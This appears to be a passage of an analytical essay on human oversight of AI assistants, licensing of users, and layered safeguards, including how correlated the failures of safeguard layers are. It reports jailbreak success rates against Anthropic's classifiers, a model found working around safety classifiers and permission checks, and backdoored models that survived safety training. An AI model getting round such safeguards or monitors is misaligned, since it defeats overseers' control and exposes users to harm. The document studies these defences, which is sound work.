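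If the assistant is wrong in 20% of cases and a human checker corrects 60% of its errors, the checker can spoil up to 15% of the correct answers before doing more harm than good. If the assistant is wrong in only 2% of cases, the limit is about 1.2%. Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human checker lowered performance where the AI alone was better than people, and highly trained experts were the most inclined to override it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2026 trial in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the AI alone.

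This calculation counts all errors equally. A checker who spoils several harmless answers may still be worth having if she catches one fatal dose, and courses could teach people to concentrate on such dangerous errors. Training should therefore teach doctors when to distrust an assistant, since simply making them more suspicious could worsen a good assistant's results.

### Members of the public

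People without medical training may not know which details to give the assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions drawn from ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or their usual source of information.

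Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than people using their normal sources.

Much went wrong in the conversations themselves. Users left out important symptoms and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words but received opposite advice.

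The models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. People may also describe their own pain more fully than an invented patient's. Still, the trial gives reason not to judge a medical assistant by its examination results. It didn't test training, so it doesn't show whether a lesson on describing symptoms would have helped.

Smaller studies have tested different kinds of training on laypeople, with mixed results. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank the options in survival problems, first alone and then after discussing their ranking with an AI assistant. The assistant often repeated their mistakes in its advice, which made the final rankings worse. After participants were trained in writing prompts, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less and gave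 better advice, but their mistakes still affected it.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that when middle-school pupils used a language model for science problems, those who had taken a short workshop were less willing to accept a vague prompt and asked more follow-up questions than those who had not. The workshop also modestly improved their performance on the task, but both groups scored low.

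Users may need more than an understanding of how models work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people act as a language model in training. Participants scored 55.2 on a ten-item scale of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for people who hadn't done it. They scored higher on understanding data and on programming AI, but not significantly higher on detecting AI or on recognising and handling its attempts to persuade them. The latter skills would be more useful to someone whose assistant flatters them.

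Teachers could instead tell people where a particular model tends to fail. An earlier attempt didn't make people more accurate. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why and found that models have groups of errors large enough to be worth teaching, so better teaching might succeed. However, a model update could make the lesson obsolete, and people who trust an old list of weaknesses may be less careful where the new version has become worse.

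### Lawyers and invented citations

Hundreds of lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a language model made up, even though lawyers pass an examination, must continue their education in most US states, and can lose their licence. Their accountability should also make them relatively careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

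The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that generally includes a court decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill found 2,184 cases in it, 1,492 of them from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 (about 59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (about 39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

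We can't tell from these counts whether lawyers are more careful than other people, because we don't know how many documents each group wrote with AI, including those whose errors nobody noticed. The counts do show that a licence and the threat of losing it haven't been enough to stop the problem. Courts or professional bodies had imposed professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. Where the database gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000. In June 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

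Stricter courts may be having some effect. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The fall isn't obvious among American lawyers. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 256 cases involving them for the year up to 27 July. Vaquill's figure of 361 eleven weeks later implies that new entries kept arriving at about the same pace, though some may concern older decisions.

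Some of these lawyers had received training or warnings. Charlotin records a Mississippi case from December 2025 in which a firm admitted misusing AI in five other cases, even though its lawyers had attended continuing legal education. The judge disqualified the lawyers and ordered an audit of all their past filings.

A clerk caught invented quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the AI assistant Claude to correct the errors and submitted the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI.

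Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose order had cited a non-existent decision and fictitious witnesses. A clerk had used a generative AI tool to draft the order.

Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and no special skill, so lack of ability doesn't explain why these people failed to do it. More lessons on how language models work would probably help little. A better remedy might be software that looks up every citation before a court accepts a document. Answers from specialised legal research tools also need checking. In a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library, tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

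### Which roles could need a licence

Licensing would be easiest for professionals who already have a licence. A medical board could add the use of AI assistants to its existing examinations and rechecks, and it already has the power to discipline doctors. A practical test for a doctor might consist of twenty cases with an assistant's advice, some of which could kill the patient if followed. To pass, the doctor would have to catch the dangerous errors without rejecting too much good advice.

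A deployer's supervisors could also be required to hold a licence if they work on one stated purpose and can stop the assistant before it does harm, such as a nurse who approves messages to patients. Her licence would cover a particular product, as a reactor operator's covers a particular plant, and she would have to requalify after a substantial update. Licensing staff who read a few conversations one week after they took place would make little sense, because any harm would already have happened.

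Developers could require a similar qualification for the few employees who can approve or withdraw updates. These employees could practise on simulated emergencies, such as an update that starts encouraging delusions in a small fraction of users. An outside examiner could test whether they recognise the problem and act in time. This scheme would cover the fewest people, and each of them can affect every user. The licence would have to protect them from dismissal for stopping a profitable release, or they might hesitate to use their authority.

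The general public would be the hardest group to train and license. A 20-hour course for a billion users would take 20 billion hours, or about ten million years of full-time work. Children, people in crisis and people who read poorly would be the least likely to pass, and requiring a licence would exclude them without making the assistant any safer for them. Many would turn to products that don't require a licence, or go without help they can't get from a doctor or lawyer.

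Licensing users is also questionable in principle. A driving licence mainly protects other people from the driver, while bad medical advice mainly hurts the person who asked for it. Adults don't need permission to read a medical textbook, and it is hard to see why they should need it to ask an assistant about the same subject. The case for restrictions is stronger where users can harm others, as with malicious software, and developers have begun to verify users in such areas. For everyone else, companies have to bear most of the responsibility, as they would under a New York bill on chatbots that do licensed work.

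### Trials that would settle the question

The missing experiment would randomise the training itself. Researchers would train half of a group of doctors, give the other half the same course after the trial, and have both halves use an assistant in their normal work. They would mix the daily cases with past ones that had a confirmed diagnosis and in which the assistant had made errors. Such natural errors are better than planted ones. They should be about as rare as in practice, because people may watch less closely when an assistant is usually right.

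The trial has to be large because errors are rare, but it is still feasible. Suppose untrained doctors catch half of the errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. They would need about 170 errors in each group. If the assistant is wrong in one case in 50, that means 8,500 cases per group, or about 43 per doctor if each group has 200 doctors. The trial would need somewhat more cases than this, because each doctor tends to repeat the same mistakes.

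The researchers should also record how often doctors reject correct advice, and compare both groups with doctors who have no assistant and with the assistant alone. They should repeat the measurements after six months and after an update to the assistant, since skills fade and habits of trust develop with use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends how to design such trials. If trained doctors caught clearly more errors and rejected no more good advice, medical boards would have a reason to require the course. Otherwise, hospitals shouldn't count human review as a reliable safeguard merely because the reviewer has a certificate.

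Courts could measure the rates of invented citations for licensed lawyers and for people representing themselves, which are missing from Charlotin's database. They would check every citation in a random sample of filings and ask the people who filed them, with a promise of no penalty, whether they had used AI. If the judges announced in half of their courts that such checks would continue with penalties, they would also learn how much the fear of being caught makes people more careful.

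Researchers could test training for the public by repeating the trial by Bean and colleagues with current models and four groups. The first would use an ordinary assistant, the second would use it after a ten-minute lesson on describing symptoms, the third would use an assistant redesigned to ask for missing symptoms, and the fourth would get both the lesson and the redesigned assistant. If the redesigned assistant helped as much as the lesson did, developers could give every user the benefit without requiring a test.

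## The case for several layers of safeguards

Certificates can be wrong, assessors can miss faults, and trained doctors can accept bad advice. Supporters of layered safeguards expect such failures. They want developers to install several measures, rather than look for one reliable enough to trust on its own, so that a user comes to harm only if all of them fail on the same occasion.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue for several layers of safeguards on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Such systems would have to be extremely safe, and Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can achieve that, because people make mistakes when they write safety software and the machines it runs on break down. They also cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe answers.

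The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model treats each safeguard as a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeal to the same idea in their published safety plans, where they call it "defence in depth". Nuclear engineers have spent decades working out what this approach requires.

### Defence in depth in a nuclear plant

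*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection. If one level fails, the next takes effect.

1. Prevention. Generous safety margins, good materials and well-trained staff keep the plant running normally.

2. Control of abnormal operation. Instruments detect a deviation, for example in temperature or pressure, and control systems correct it.

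3. Control of the accidents that the designers planned for. If a coolant pipe breaks, for example, safety systems start up to prevent damage to the core.

4. Control of severe accidents. Staff use whatever still works, including any source of fresh water, to cool the core and protect the containment building around it.

5. Emergency response outside the plant. The authorities measure radiation, shelter or evacuate people, and control food supplies.

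Prevention has priority because engineers can predict a plant's behaviour much better in normal operation than after something has gone wrong. The original concept had three levels, and engineers extended it to five as they learned from severe accidents, including the one at Three Mile Island. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses all five.

Three design rules make the safety systems reliable. Redundancy means installing more equipment than the job needs, such as two pumps where one would do. A single fire could destroy both pumps if they stood in the same room, so engineers also require physical separation. Separation doesn't prevent other common-cause failures, such as a design fault shared by both pumps. Engineers guard against those with diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment.

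The IAEA's advisers also warned that an operating company may not keep a plant running without one level just because the others still work, and that plans for managing a severe accident don't justify poor design at earlier levels. A developer that followed the same rule would have to restrict its assistant whenever, for example, the classifier that detects suicidal users broke down.

Layers could also spare assessors the 30 million trials needed to show that a single safeguard fails less than once in 10 million conversations. The IAEA's advisers pointed out that if a plant has several independent levels, each component needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can observe moderate failure rates. An assessor can show a failure rate below 1 in 200 with about 600 trials without a failure. Several such safeguards combined could be very reliable, provided that they don't fail together.

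### The path of one message

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to hurt themselves or someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the tests and safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes many of the layers that can apply to such a message. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards.

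Developers can remove dangerous documents from the training data before anyone uses the model. The model then can't easily provide a recipe that wasn't in its training data, however a criminal words the request. This filtering causes no delay for users, but it also withholds the knowledge from honest chemists. It is most useful against deliberate misuse that depends on rare technical knowledge. It makes little sense for information about the danger of mixing cleaning products, which parents need. Anthropic says its methods for filtering training data include classifiers, though developers also use such filters just to improve the quality of the text.

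Once the message arrives, the model processes it together with the earlier conversation. Training has made the model likely to refuse some requests and answer others with care, so it might name the products to keep apart without giving quantities. This trained behaviour can reduce all four kinds of harm, because a developer can train for any situation it thinks of. Anthropic tested the behaviour on single harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Without standing instructions, the model avoided helping in 94.7% of cases and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged the harmful act but included practical details.

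On claude.ai, Anthropic's product for the public, the model also receives standing safety instructions. These raised its score to 99.5%, but it then refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. If one in 100 messages on sensitive subjects is harmful, then over 10,000 such messages the instructions would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile if the harmful answers could get someone killed, but not if they would do little damage.

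A classifier on the input can block a message before the model answers. It processes only what the user has written, so it works best when the request itself is plainly dangerous. A classifier on the output checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut off a dangerous answer partway, even if the question looked innocent. Both classifiers require extra computation, may add a little delay, and sometimes block honest users. Anthropic uses them mainly against misuse such as weapons development and cyberattacks, so a question about bleach should normally pass.

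When a classifier flags a request, the product can pass it to another model instead of refusing it. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests flagged by Fable 5.1's classifiers. An attacker then gets no more help with hacking than the older model would give, and an honest programmer still gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless security work and are more likely to do so than those on its Opus 5 model. It made them more cautious because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

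A user who seems suicidal needs help more than a different model. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic scans conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm and shows a banner that directs the user to helplines. A false alarm does little harm because a banner is much less disruptive than a refusal, so the developer can make the scan sensitive. But the banner helps only if the user contacts someone.

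Account-level detection covers many conversations, so it might reveal that the person asking about gases has asked twenty related questions that week. The developer can then restrict or close the account. This makes the layer useful against persistent misuse, but the user will already have received some answers. If the developer closes an account by mistake, an innocent user loses the whole service instead of one answer.

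Checks after the event can also find unauthorised actions. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

Human reviewers can weigh circumstances that software misses, but they can read very few messages. Anthropic's latest classifiers against weapons development refuse about 0.05% of queries. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that rate would produce nine million refusals a week. Reading each for two minutes would take about 7,500 full-time reviewers, and that covers only one subject. Developers therefore must reserve human review for the most serious cases, and even then it often comes too late to prevent the harm.

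Limits on age and time apply regardless of a message's content. Anthropic allows only adults to use claude.ai. According to *Anthropic - Protecting the Well-Being of Users*, a third party's summary of the company's policy, users confirm their own age and classifiers flag signs that they are younger. These checks protect some children from conversations that could harm them, but they miss others who lie about their age and may restrict adults whom the classifiers mistake for children. A time limit, like the one for children in California's Adam's Law, shortens harmful conversations but also interrupts harmless ones.

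Few of these layers do much to prevent wrong advice. If a mother asks how much paracetamol to give her child and the model answers with the adult dose, the classifiers find no dangerous request and the account shows no suspicious pattern. To catch such errors, a deployer needs another kind of layer, such as an ordinary program that compares each dose with a stored maximum.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

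Developers have published unusually detailed measurements for one of these layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a pair of classifiers, one for the input and one for the output. Anthropic trained them on large numbers of example conversations generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the assistant may and may not help with. The rules might allow chemistry homework, for example, but not the production of chemical weapons. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

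A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But they required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse a further 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, which is a method that works on most questions about a subject.

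Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which Anthropic built to protect its Sonnet 4.5 model. It works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple formula, calculates a danger score from the numbers that the model produces internally as it processes the conversation. The model has to produce these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. The software averages the score over neighbouring words, so that one alarming word doesn't stop a chemistry lesson.

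2. If the score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate classifier examines the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The design follows the nuclear rule of diversity, because the probe and the classifier work from different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. They compared four systems, including their own version of the 2025 design. In the table below, a serious weakness is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

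| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system is much cheaper to run. Anthropic puts the extra computing it needs at about 1%, so cost is no longer much of a reason for a developer to leave out such a layer.

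The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found only one serious weakness in the new system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours of work. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak. Testers in the same programme also found none when the two classifiers were used in stages, but experts outside the programme later found one in that system, with substantial effort.

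Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, and two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, though, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be below 0.05%.

Fable 5.1 has a similar two-stage system against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, an outside testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to defeat it without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by another testing company, Gray Swan, obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or borderline questions. These are good results against skilled opponents, but they concern requests for technical help.

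### Safeguards in long conversations

A lonely user who talks to an assistant every night may never ask for anything forbidden, so a classifier that looks for weapon recipes would find nothing to flag even if it processed every conversation in full. It would also miss the harm in some conversations about eating. Anthropic's reviewers found that when users described severely restricting their food, the model still tended to calculate calorie figures, mostly to persuade them to eat more. A person with an eating disorder can treat such a figure as a limit to stay under.

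To test longer conversations, Anthropic's experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics. Another model plays this user, and a grader judges whether the assistant behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows Fable 5.1's results for suicide and self-harm, and for child safety, which includes requests that could help someone abuse a child. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in practice.

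| Test | Model without standing instructions | Model on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversation | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single message | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, whole conversation | 84% | 100% |

A long conversation gives the model more chances to fail, but this probably explains only part of the drop to 60%. If each reply failed independently at the single-message rate of 0.7%, a conversation with 20 replies would still go well 87% of the time. Grading may account for some of the remaining gap, since an answer can be harmless without being appropriate. But the reviewers noticed that the model had trouble sticking to a safety judgement as a conversation went on. It sometimes acknowledged self-harm as a way of coping, or agreed with users' fears about seeking help, even while it discouraged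 self-harm and recommended human support. Anthropic partly corrected this before release by changing claude.ai's standing instructions.

The standing instructions clearly help, but the figures are rough. The margins of error are 14 percentage points either side of the 60% and seven either side of the 94%, which suggests Anthropic used only about 50 conversations for each. If the true failure rate on claude.ai is 6%, about one in 17 such conversations goes wrong before any other layer acts. Simulated conversations also can't reproduce weeks of growing dependence.

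It is hard to tell whether models are improving in this respect. In December 2025, Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm for Opus 4.5, 78% for Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The 2026 card gives 69% for Opus 5 without standing instructions and 90% with them. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so we can't compare these figures directly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in the conversation than previous models had.

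A school or clinic that rents the model and adds its own instructions doesn't automatically get the instructions that raised the score from 60% to 94%. Anthropic encourages these deployers to add comparable safeguards. If the nuclear rule against running a plant with a level of protection missing applied to them, they would have to add them before letting anyone in distress use the assistant.

Vulnerable users therefore have fewer layers of protection than the potential victims of a weapon do. Much of their protection depends on the model and its standing instructions, which are not separate safeguards in the sense used in nuclear safety, because the instructions work only if the model applies them correctly. The crisis banner adds some protection when a user shows distress, but someone developing a delusion may sound cheerful and not trigger it.

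Supporters of layering would respond by adding safeguards for this kind of harm. A separate classifier could compare a user's conversations over several weeks and look for signs such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. The developer would have to keep and analyse very private conversations, and someone would have to decide what to do about an alarm.

A time limit is much simpler. It needs only a clock, so it works even when the model and every classifier have misjudged the user. But it could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis, so the product would need to offer a way to reach a person before closing the conversation.

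## Whether the layers fail together

If an AI assistant had three safeguards that failed independently and each missed fewer than 1 in 200 harmful requests, fewer than 1 in 8 million would get past all three. Safeguards fail independently when a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the next any more likely. If they don't fail independently, multiplying their miss rates isn't valid, and three layers may be little better than one.

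### The arithmetic of shared failures

Take three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a language that rarely appears in their training data. Engineers can estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a layer's failures that have a common cause. If *n* layers each miss a fraction *p* of requests, the fraction that gets past all of them is

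β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The first term, for common-cause failures, is 1% here, and the second, for coincidental failures, is 0.07%. The layers together therefore miss about 1.07%, over ten times as much as independent layers would. A fourth layer with the same weakness could reduce only the 0.07%. Shared failures increase the miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. With the same β, three safeguards that each miss 1 in 200 requests would together miss about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 8 million if they were independent.

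Researchers often measure how much two layers fail together by the correlation of their failures, φ, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same requests. If each layer misses a fraction *p* of requests, a fraction *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*) gets past both. With *p* at 10% and φ at 0.5, 5.5% of requests get past both layers, compared with 1% if the failures were independent. In that case, the second layer misses 55% of the requests that the first misses.

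Layers can fail together without sharing any defect, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose each of three layers misses 5% of ordinary requests and 55% of difficult ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Each layer then misses 10% of requests on average. Even if the layers fail independently on any particular request, about 1.7% of requests get past all three, roughly seventeen times the 0.1% found by multiplying the averages.

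*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses a general formula from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee for how often two checks miss the same case. The formula multiplies the checks' average miss rates and adds their covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from case to case.

Managers can also be a common cause of failure, as when Boeing's assumption about pilots weakened several safeguards at once. An AI developer in a hurry could similarly weaken several layers with one decision.

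### Programs written separately

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, running the versions side by side and taking the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its wing flaps. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

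Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version had to process radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

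The programs were individually very good, with six of the 27 never failing and 23 succeeding on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Drawing the programs from two universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

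Some students had made the same mathematical mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the ones that many people make. If this is also true of safeguards, testing and repairing each layer separately will make the layers more reliable, but their remaining failures will overlap more.

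Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program and that voting might still be worthwhile. Advocates of the method replied that better development practices could make shared faults rarer.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The 69 attempts used different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs from several agent systems contained the same geometrical mistake.

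Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Taking a vote among five programs' outputs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, where checking against a second program's output would be most useful.

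### Errors that language models share

Developers often use one language model to check another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

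In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A deployer that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the answer as correct.

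Adding more judges doesn't help much. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a φ of 0.39 for nine AI judges, so they are worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

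Buying models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42 on one set of questions, about the same as among Google's Gemini models. Adding five freely downloadable models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8, but did not always make the majority vote more accurate, because the added models were weaker. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

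These studies give a reason to expect safeguards' failures to be correlated. But a classifier trained for one narrow task may behave differently from a general model acting as a judge, so the studies don't show how often safeguards miss the same harmful request.

### Measurements of layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this more directly in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They placed seven safeguards around a small open model and had an automated attacker try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, in three rounds. Without safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts. One classifier on its own reduced this to 3%, and another safeguard reduced it to 65%. The other five made no clear difference.

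Among the six weaker safeguards, the failures of each pair correlated at 0.59 on average. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation, 0.62, between separate runs of the attacker with no safeguards, because the attacker tended to succeed on the same requests each time. Differences in how easily the unprotected model answered each request explained 71% of the correlation between the safeguards, so only part of it could reflect a shared weakness. On a second model, which refused more readily, these differences explained 34%.

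The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that these safeguards share a design defect. An attack does the same harm whether the layers failed together because of a shared defect or because the request was hard to block, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If the model is easily made to give certain answers, replacing one filter with another may achieve little, and the developer may do better to retrain the model or remove the dangerous knowledge from its training data.

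Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the safeguards in combination. The six weaker ones together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The researchers had predicted 47%, by counting the requests on which all six had failed separately. None of the four pairs they tried let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. All seven safeguards together let through 2%, which was not clearly better than the 3% for the strong classifier alone.

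The seven layers also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while the unprotected model refused 8%. The rate predicted from testing the layers separately was 60%. Some safeguards changed what the model or the later layers received, and the combination refused requests that no single safeguard had refused.

The results also depended on the attacker. A different automated attacker used about a thirtieth of the search effort but got past the strong classifier in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first attacker. A developer that had tested only against the first attacker would have greatly overestimated how well its best layer worked.

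Both models were small and dated from 2023, and each attack was a single message, so the rates don't apply to a current commercial assistant, whose safeguards may be much better. But they still show that testing each layer separately can make the whole system look safer than it is.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Besides the classifiers and filters around a model, developers rely on alignment techniques, which are meant to make the model itself behave as intended. Dung and Mai argue that these techniques may share failure modes, the conditions under which a technique might not keep a system safe. They imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques would add no protection.

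Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven possible failure modes. The techniques include training a model on people's ratings of its answers and having two models debate in front of a human judge. One failure mode is that developers refuse to accept a technique's cost or the loss of performance it causes. Another is that models suddenly become too capable for a technique to work. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, with notable variation between them.

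Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite one experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever its input contained a certain trigger. The researchers found that three standard kinds of safety training could together fail to remove the behaviour. This is good evidence that several kinds of training can share a weakness, though the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately.

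Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because both work so differently from the techniques they analysed. Their argument therefore applies most to developers that rely on several kinds of training, and less to those that also restrict what the finished system can do.

They also recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of the others. For example, if a first layer misses 10% of requests, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation (φ) of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% of requests missed by both. An independent second layer that misses 20% leaves 2%.

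### Designing layers to differ

Supporters of layering can accept all this evidence and still recommend more layers. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5.5% prevents almost half of the remaining harm. A second layer is useful whenever it stops something the first missed, provided it doesn't refuse too many honest users.

Strengthening each layer also helps, even if the layers' failures are correlated. In the beta-factor example, halving each layer's miss rate roughly halves the joint rate, though it would cut the joint rate of independent layers to an eighth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts needed much longer to defeat the safeguards of some newer models than those of older ones. They had still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

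Developers can also choose layers that have less in common. Ghanem lists six things that two checks may share: their training data, the model they descend from, the company's training methods, the surrounding software, the type of check, and the standard they check against. A model from another company differs in some of these ways, but both companies have probably trained on much of the same public text.

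Layers that work from different signals can help, as with the probe and classifier that Anthropic combined. Rules in an ordinary program, such as a payment limit, a table of maximum doses or a clock that ends a session, can differ even more. They don't depend on a model's training data, so they can't repeat the model's misconceptions. Ghanem argues that such checks can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. These checks and the other layers can also share a mistake in the written policy behind them. If the policy overlooks a way of harming children, the programmer may leave it out of the rules, the classifier may never learn to flag it, and a reviewer may approve it.

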